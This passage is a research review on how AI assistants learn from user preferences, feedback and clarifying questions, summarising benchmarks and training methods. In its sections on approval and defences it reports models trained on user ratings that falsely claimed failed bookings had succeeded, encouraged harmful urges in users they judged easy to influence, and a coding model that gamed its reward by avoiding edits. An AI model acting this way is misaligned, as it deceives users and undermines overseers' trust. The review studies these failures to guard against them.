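Even when the right preference is already in the prompt, current models often apply it where it doesn't fit. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs and answered both appropriately in only 3.6–18.3%. Some of these failures are debatable. In one, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for coffee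 from an urn. Claude advised skipping it and going to another shop later. This counted as a failure, though such a user might well agree with the advice.

Memory can also encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, even though the stored memories were true.

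### From remembering to complying

An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected one programmer's corrections to coding agents over about two months, such as instructions to clean up temporary files. They then gave six models new tasks where the same preferences applied. The models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no reminder, 42.5% with a memory system called Mem0, and 55.0% with all the rules written in the prompt. Supplying only the relevant rules did no better (54.0%). Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it in the finished work.

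Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, keeps a correction only if the user seems to want it to last, and records where it applies and any exceptions. It compares each new correction with the existing rules so that it can revise an old rule instead of storing a contradictory one. Where possible, it also prepares an automatic check that runs while the agent works and requests changes if the agent has broken the rule.

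On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 93.0% of rounds with Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce. It did the tasks about equally well with both. When the agent read TellOnce's relevant rules without the checks, the figure was 55.5%, so most of the improvement over Mem0 came from better rules and the rest from the checks. Simulated users supplied the corrections, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test the system over long periods in which preferences keep changing.

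If a stored memory is wrong, the user may have to correct the memory itself. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents had saved users' doubtful claims in their notes. Retracting a claim in conversation lowered one agent's later failure rate only from 36.3% to 33.6%, and correcting the notes worked better. OpenAI warns that deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and tells users to remove the information everywhere it appears, including files and connected apps.

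## Can models be trained on the feedback in real conversations?

A correction stored in a prompt or a memory helps only the user who made it. Developers can also use corrections to change a model's weights, so that it makes the same mistake less often with everyone. Feedback is common in real conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public set of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 26.5% returned to an earlier request and added feedback, such as a clarification. Only 1.25% were praise.

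A rating shows whether the user liked a particular reply, but a follow-up message has to be interpreted. If an employee who received a quarterly report writes "now do fiscal quarters", they may be correcting the first report or asking for a second one. The message also doesn't show what a better reply would have been. Feedback is also hard to find. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up in about 100 conversations by hand, and GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback.

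The crudest method is to turn each follow-up message into a rating of the model's reply. Liu and colleagues did this with KTO, a form of preference training that needs only a good or bad label for each reply. The results were mixed, and this method discards the user's explanation of what was wrong. Other methods try to use the content of the message.

### Learning from hindsight

A model can often improve its reply once it has read the user's complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model without ratings or a separate judge. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for yes or no only. The method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), handles this as follows:

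1. The model reads the conversation up to its reply again, with the objection added. A note explains that this is a future message from the user and tells the model to use it as guidance.
2. The model doesn't write a new reply. It goes through the old one and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token, given the tokens before it.
3. Each token gets a score, which compares this probability with the one the model gives without seeing the objection.
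4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

The score of the i-th token is

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i),

where x is the conversation before the reply, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the reply before it, and π is the probability the model gives.

Suppose the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.80 before reading the objection and 0.84 after. The score is log(0.84 / 0.80) = 0.05, so training hardly changes it. If the probability of continuing with a comma falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the comma scores log(0.03 / 0.60) = −3.0, and training strongly discourages it. After training, the model is more likely to stop after one word when someone asks for a yes or no, even without an objection to read. Scoring each token is more precise than giving a whole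 conversation a single reward.

The same formula gets almost no signal from unrelated messages. In another example, a user asks for a friendly email about a project and then asks what 27 × 4 is. The second question doesn't change how the model would write the email, so the two probabilities are almost equal and the scores are close to 0. Developers therefore don't have to remove every change of subject. But the formula also gets almost no signal when a user gives up on a bad reply and moves on.

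Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as statistical evidence about which reply it gave. If it did, training would often reinforce the behaviour the user objected to. For example, a complaint about a long answer is good evidence that the answer was long, so training would favour long answers. The method depends on the model treating the follow-up as guidance instead, so the experiments support it better than the theory does.

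The main experiments used WildFeedback, a set of conversations containing feedback that other researchers had filtered from WildChat. About 14,000 of these conversations had at least one follow-up, which gave around 50,000 replies to learn from. The table shows scores in per cent for two sizes of Qwen3 and, for the larger one, the result of training on 14,000 unfiltered conversations.

| Benchmark | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after | 8B, after unfiltered data |
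|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mostly maths and code) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved by at most 1.8 points on any of these tests. The gains don't come from copying the replies in the data, which older GPT models had written. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9.

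The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This was an easy test, because the simulated user commented on the style of every reply, and the model that simulated the user also acted as the judge, with the same description of the user.

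### Why another study found little benefit

Liu and colleagues had got a more discouraging result in July 2025. They took replies that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones in two ways, either from the user's request alone or with the old reply and the feedback as well. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with the new replies. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results for conversations from WildChat:

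| Replies used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model, so the last two rows are the ones to compare. Using the feedback raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up worse than it started. With conversations from a second collection, the feedback again lowered both WildBench scores and raised the MT-Bench score only for Vicuna.

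Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations: targeted feedback may help only with easier tasks, or learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. The second seems more convincing, because a reply written with the feedback can contain things that weren't in the request, and a model trained to produce that reply from the request alone learns to add details nobody asked for. This does the most harm when the request is already complete, as requests in WildBench tend to be. It may also be why Andukuri and colleagues' model made things up when they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers.

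Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had a Llama model revise its replies using the feedback, then used DPO to train it to prefer the revisions. On held-out conversations with real users, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% when the revisions did not use the feedback. On two standard benchmarks, the feedback added only about 1 point. So its content was more useful for ordinary requests, where users leave more unsaid, than for the benchmarks.

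Filtering may matter even more. Jin and colleagues removed low-quality examples, including any revision that a reward model scored below the original reply. Training on the remaining examples improved results on real conversations by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 without the filter. Liu and colleagues don't describe a filter like this.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead, since the judges in their own tests often failed to recognise real corrections. Liu and colleagues' reward model rated replies written with the feedback higher only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the feedback, and 48% when it was. Poor judges might well explain that gap, but they don't easily explain why the same training helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, since GPT-4 scored both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they tested only revisions. If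 they are right, a filter that relies on a reward model may also be discarding some of the best corrections.

The two main studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found that training on this feedback can make a model better at general requests but worse at hard prompts. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, this happened to the smaller model, and to the larger one when it learned from unfiltered conversations. Their study also used newer models and different benchmarks, so its better results may not be due to the method alone.

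### What users think but don't write

All these methods miss dissatisfaction that users keep to themselves. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to use a chatbot for tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, participants could note why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply, and these notes were hidden from the chatbot. The study collected 10,174 thoughts from 2,155 conversations with 20 models.

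In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. According to the notes, the user is anxious, travelling abroad for the first time, and going to a conference. The chatbot gives a standard checklist, which the user finds generic because it ignores the conference, but the user's next message only asks for a structured breakdown. A model trained on that message would learn something about layout, but not that the checklist should have covered the conference.

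Users' messages often left out much of what they were thinking. A language model scored how much of each thought the user's message conveyed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average was 3.22 for users' reasons and 2.00 for their reactions to the previous reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably guess these reactions. Their guesses averaged 2.54 on a similar scale, even though they usually saw the user's next message. The thoughts contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that a reply was right.

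The researchers then revised the unsatisfactory replies and used DPO to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the revisions. Its style-adjusted score on Arena-Hard rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when users' messages guided the revisions, and to 48.1% when users' thoughts guided them. Using the thoughts also produced more than twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the extra 4.5 points. Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the model understood these users better.

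Few people would write down their thoughts during everyday use, and knowing they have to may change what they think. The participants had given informed consent, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say that learning from ordinary users also requires transparency and consent. Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's conversations could leak private information.

### Approval is not intent

Users sometimes approve of replies that don't serve them. Liu and colleagues found that the messages leading up to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for going along with inappropriate requests. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), real conversations that risked undermining users' judgement or control over their choices had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

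OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

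OpenAI's checks before launch also relied partly on user approval. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. Measuring approval in a trial is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too good at winning approval.

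Optimising a model more strongly for approval can lead to behaviour worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they used KTO to make well-rated replies more likely, then collected new conversations from the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had been safety-trained.

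In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Users didn't have to be gullible to give a thumbs-up, because they believed they had the ticket they wanted.

In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

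The simulated users followed their prompts, so the experiments can't measure how often real users would reward such behaviour. But they show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of users who reward the behaviour, and to treat them differently.

### Defences

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they didn't do much to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which would make the problem harder to notice.

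The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other tasks, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned bad habits from the borderline cases that got through.

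Training on what users say, rather than on whether they seem pleased, avoids some of these problems but not all of them. A user who believes a false booking confirmation won't correct it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that asks the model to reread its reply, but haven't tested this.

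In one post, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users rate the model well. In another, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither post gives evidence of how well these measures work.

Another option is to reward the model based on what users do with its output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

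But the model also learned to exploit the reward, part of which depended on its edits. It began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward would have kept pushing it to ask more and edit less. They caught the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the reward.

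## How much does asking improve the result?

A model that asks more questions isn't necessarily more useful, as Cursor found. Measuring what questions are worth takes a baseline, which is how well the model does when it can't ask anything. It helps to have a ceiling too, which is how well the model does with all the missing information from the start. The share of the gap that asking closes is

(result after asking − result without asking) ÷ (result with complete information − result without asking).

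By this measure, CLARITI's questions about incomplete software reports closed 75% of the gap. Few experiments include all three conditions, and the gap varies greatly by type of task.

### Interviewing people about their preferences

When a model has to predict someone's tastes or moral judgements, much of the information it needs exists only in that person's head. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could get this information by interviewing people. GPT-4 is now very old, but the study used real people and compared interviews with the obvious alternative of having people write down what they want.

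Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to describe either which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Most of them answered questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or asked them to judge invented examples. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some of those in the article task labelled existing articles instead.

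Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. An estimate of 0.8 for yes scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The baseline was GPT-4's score when it had no information about the person.

Interviews improved on the baseline in all three tasks, although for email addresses only the invented examples produced a statistically significant gain. In the article task, interviews also did significantly better than labelling articles. Li and colleagues report that interviews beat the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also took speed of learning into account. It is unclear why they count ten comparisons, since three kinds of question in three tasks should give nine. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in every task,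 though the moral task had too few participants for a conclusive result. The paper shows the gains only in charts, and each method had at most 31 participants per task, so the study is better evidence that interviews can help than of how much they help.

Participants rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and judging examples or answering yes-or-no questions tended to be easier.

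People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. In the article task, they rated the coverage 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the email address task, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than the baseline. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. An interviewer can ask about such a case before the user commits to a rule that doesn't match their judgement.

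### Finding missing facts

A model can guess correctly without asking good questions, so measuring how much its questions help requires a baseline without them. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a mid-sized Qwen3 model multiple-choice medical cases with only the initial information about each patient and no chance to ask questions. It chose the right answer in 58–69% of cases, depending on the set of cases, and in 86–91% when given full information. Questions could therefore add at most 22 to 28 percentage points, and a model that asked useless questions could still be right most of the time.

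Huang and colleagues' own benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, makes guessing less rewarding. It has 5,251 problems, ranging from logic puzzles to diagnoses. In most of them, the model lacks between one and four facts that together settle the answer. It can ask for one fact at a time, deciding after each reply whether to ask for another or answer. The same problem appears with different correct answers, so always guessing the most likely one doesn't work. The benchmark separately records whether the model obtained enough facts to settle the answer and whether it answered correctly. The missing facts are about the problem, not what the user wants, so the benchmark tests only part of what an assistant needs.

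The table shows results for logic puzzles with three missing facts. Each puzzle asks whether a statement about someone is true.

| Model | Questions asked | Obtained enough facts | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.4 | 71.3% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.7 | 27.5% | 61.8% |

Luck explains much of Gemini's 67.5% score. It would have scored about 70% if it had answered correctly whenever it had enough facts and tossed a coin otherwise. GPT-5 was more thorough, but in 81.5% of these puzzles it kept asking questions after it had enough facts. The extra questions don't lower its benchmark score, but a user might mind them.

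Huang and colleagues also found that, in the logic puzzles and in problems about gene regulation, models often did better when they spread their questions over several turns than when they asked the same number at once. An example on the project page for *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* suggests why. A patient has arm pain, and the model asks where it is worst. If the patient says the hand, the model should next ask whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If the patient says the forearm, it should ask about redness. A single batch would have to include both questions, and one would be wasted. Separate turns also let a model recover from a poor start. In the logic puzzles, models that asked a useless first question and a useful second one obtained enough facts nearly as often as those that started well.

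Simple maths problems were an exception. They need every missing number, whatever the others turn out to be, so the model gains little by waiting for each answer before asking for the next. When models could ask for only one number per turn, some stopped early and guessed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B obtained enough numbers in 99% of problems with two missing, but in only 60% of those with four.

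Spreading questions out also makes the user reply more often. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore scores coding models on how few turns they need. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 turns to recover a missing detail and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4, partly because GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message. Grouping questions makes sense when the answers don't affect each other, such as how to sort a list and what type of data it holds, but an extra turn is more useful when one answer determines the next question.

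How much asking helps also depends on how well the model uses the answers. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed games of 20 Questions, the stronger models identified the hidden object more often.

### Improving a search

A search engine can ask a question before it shows its results. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ambiguous queries from ClariQ, a public collection that records what each user was looking for. A GPT model wrote several candidate questions, and the system kept the better ones. A simulated user answered, and the engine searched again with the extra text. The study compared these questions with ones from a simpler prompt and ones written by people.

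The measure was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. With a Llama-based search model, the system's questions scored 0.704, the plainer prompt's 0.693 and people's 0.622. With BM25, a standard keyword search method, the scores were 0.298, 0.276 and 0.280, in the same order. The form of the questions may explain part of the difference. About 81% of people's questions called for a yes or no, and a "no" can leave most of the possibilities open. The system offered a list of options 73% of the time.

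The options may also have helped just by adding relevant words to the new search, which generally included the text of the question along with the answer. None of these comparisons included a search with the original query alone, so they show that some questions are more useful than others, but not how much asking improves the results.

The result also depended on who answered the questions. When Siro and colleagues paired the human-written questions with answers from real people, BM25 scored 0.296, compared with 0.280 for simulated answers.

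### Building software for a client

Building software for a client is a harder test because an agent has to discover several requirements and then meet all of them. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000 in total. They chose jobs whose software could run without the client's accounts and whose results they could test, and left out design work that is hard to judge objectively.

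In the original jobs, clients revealed some of their requirements only while talking to the freelancer. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the requests and conversations, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. This gave 512 requirements, about five per task. Each has its own tests and a question to check whether the agent has understood it.

A task runs as follows:

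1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of files. Its instructions tell it to clarify critical details, such as how the client will run the software and what output it should produce.
2. The agent questions a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. There is no limit on the number of questions, but the agent can't start coding yet.
3. A supervisor, also played by Luna, checks every reply for accuracy, completeness and scope. It sends faulty replies back for revision before the agent sees them.
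4. When the agent decides it knows enough, the system copies the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software without further help from the client. In the other, it answers the questions about the requirements. The runs are separate because those questions could give away something the agent had failed to ask about.

The agent passes a task only if its software passes every test. Li and colleagues ran two models on all 100 tasks under three conditions.

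| Model and measure | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, understanding score | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, understanding score | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

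Asking closed 62% of the gap in tasks passed for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. These gains are far too large to be due to chance. But even with complete requirements, the models failed more than a quarter of the tasks between them, so missing information wasn't the only difficulty.

Nine models did the tasks with questions allowed. The cost covers the agent's own questions and coding.

| Model | Tasks passed | Understanding score | Cost per task |
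|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

With 100 tasks, each pass rate is uncertain by 9 or 10 points either way, so the order of the top models could easily be different. Astra may also have had an advantage, since it extracted the requirements and helped write the tests. Only Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, the two cheapest models, have a baseline without questions, so the results don't show whether Astra gained more from asking or is better at programming.

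The agents' main weakness was that they stopped asking too soon. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 33.6–53.7% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. Models showed a similar tendency on the logic puzzles in MT-InfoSeek. They nearly always recognised that facts were missing, but when two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

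Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully disclosed a hidden requirement, the agents still got it wrong in 2.8–6.4% of cases, and gave an incomplete or uncertain account in another 2.4–14.9%. They also failed to carry out some requirements they could explain. In one task, Luna correctly said that malformed data should cause an error, but its code converted an invalid empty input into a valid one, so no error appeared.

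Letting models ask questions for longer didn't help. In a separate experiment, Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash could keep questioning the client while they coded, and they passed only 26% and 13% of tasks, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new answers with their earlier assumptions.

All these figures measure how well agents ask under good conditions. They don't show how often agents would ask unprompted, because they were instructed to clarify. The supervisor also protected them from bad answers. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, which corrected 46% of them. Without it, about 6% of all replies would have misled the agents. The simulated client also had every requirement in writing, whereas a real client may not know some of them.

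Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how well agents ask questions separately from how inclined they are to ask. They had GPT-4o remove much of the detail from 500 real reports of software problems. When agents had to question a simulated user, they solved up to 74% more problems than when they worked from the shortened reports alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older and weaker model, reached 54%.

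When asking was optional, the same models often did not ask. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. Qwen 3 Coder asked about none of them, even when it was told that questions were critical to success.

### Which tasks gain the most?

Asking helps most when only the user has the missing information. In one of *ClarEval*'s experiments, GPT-4o solved 9% of programming exercises when the researchers removed the goal, removed a condition or made a term vague, and 89% once they resolved the ambiguity. GPT-4o didn't ask any questions itself, so 89% is an upper limit on what asking could achieve. Still, the 80-point gap is about three times as wide as in the medical cases, where the model could often guess the answer from the first symptoms and the list of options.

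An agent gains less from asking for something it could look up. In *Ambig-SWE*, agents sometimes asked which files to change, although they could have found them by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate was 22 points higher when it had this information. The difference was only 6 points for the more capable Sonnet 4, and Qwen 3 Coder did 3 points worse with the information, apparently because it searched the code again. The agents chose when to ask, so the answers may not have caused all of these differences.

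Questions are also more valuable when errors are more serious. In *SWE-Clar*, one unmet requirement is enough to fail a task. Suppose a task has five requirements and the agent has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. At 37.5%, Luna's rate without questions, it would pass fewer than 1% of tasks. At 82.7%, Luna's rate after asking, it would pass 39%. Luna's actual pass rates of 6% and 49% were higher because its failures tended to fall in the same tasks, but the increase was similar. A wrong guess in a search is usually less serious, because the user can scroll down or try again. None of these experiments varied the seriousness of an error while keeping the task the same, so this claim rests mainly on the theory of when a question is worth asking.

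The largest gains also come from tasks with a checkable outcome. If a client says that a search with no matches should return an empty list, the agent can test for that before delivery. When someone explains when it is acceptable to steal bread, the agent may still apply the principle differently than they would. But checkable outcomes also make gains easier to detect. In the image-generation study, a large gain in recovered details barely showed in the similarity scores. Some of the apparent advantage of software over more personal tasks may therefore come from better tests.

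## When should an agent interrupt a long task to ask?

A question that would help at the start of a task may be of little use by the end, because the agent may have to undo every action it based on a wrong assumption. If the assistant in the quarterly-report example asks only after emailing the report to the board, rebuilding the report won't be enough. But at the start, an agent that hasn't opened the files may ask for something they contain, or may not notice that anything is missing.

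### What a late answer is worth

Gulati and colleagues, who came up with the quarterly-report example, describe the loss with a simple bound:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × [1 − C(t)].

C(t) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depended on the missing information. If the answer about quarters is worth 4.5 at the start, it is worth at most 1.8 once 60% of the agent's actions have depended on the choice of quarters. Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to grow fastest when the goal is missing, since the goal shapes nearly every step. They expected it to grow more slowly when an input is missing, such as which table holds the customer records, since only some steps use it.

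The bound assumes that the agent can't undo anything. Taken literally, it also makes the answer worthless if the agent's first action depends on the answer, even though redoing one action is easy. The bound is more useful for describing the idea than for calculation.

To measure the decline, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete versions of tasks that Pu and colleagues had prepared for *LHAW*. They switched off the agents' tool for asking questions and inserted the missing information as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent needed with complete instructions. In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never got it. They tested four models, with three attempts at each combination, for a total of over 6,000 runs. Because the message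 arrived whether or not the agent had noticed that something was missing, the experiment measures the value of an answer separately from the agent's ability to ask for it.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tasks are short, requiring 6 to 20 actions with various tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real code.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
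|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

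On MCP-Atlas, agents needed missing information about the goal almost immediately. When it came 30% of the way through a task, three quarters of its benefit was gone. These tasks are so short that the 10% mark is the first or second action. One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis, and without further detail the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When a message specified CSV at the 10% mark, they used the right format from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

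Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task, but the evidence on MCP-Atlas is thin. Agents that got the information 30% or 50% of the way through scored 0.36, compared with 0.33 for agents that never got it, a difference of about one in 28 pairs of task and model. On SWE-Bench Pro, the information seemed to help clearly at 50%, but it also seemed to help at 90%. The effect of information about inputs wasn't statistically significant at any point by the study's own test. The only significant gains came from information about goals and constraints, given by the 30% point, in tasks that fail without the missing detail.

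Gulati and colleagues' results show that clarification after the midpoint of a task can still help agents, which contradicts their abstract's claim that any kind of clarification that late leaves agents worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned of a constraint 90% of the way through a task scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned of it, and late information about goals and inputs also helped. The clearest exception is on MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 0.25 with late information about inputs and 0.33 without it, but that difference comes from about two pairs of task and model.

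Late answers may do less harm in coding tasks because an agent can edit a program again after learning what it should do. But the experiment's design also makes late answers look better than they are on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of its tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so on those tasks all five messages arrived at the first action and none was really late.

Information that arrives late can make an agent's work worse. One task in a third benchmark, a simulated office called TheAgentCompany, asked for a budget report without mentioning that all figures had to be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale what they had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding and formatting errors that left them with lower scores than agents that were never told. Agents solved at most 29% of the benchmark's tasks even with complete instructions, so its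 overall results are weak evidence about timing.

A delay also wastes work, even when the agent recovers. Some actions that agents took before the message never occurred in runs with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from 0% to 22% as the message came later. This share is an upper limit on the waste, since some of those actions were exploration that may have helped.

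### When agents choose the moment

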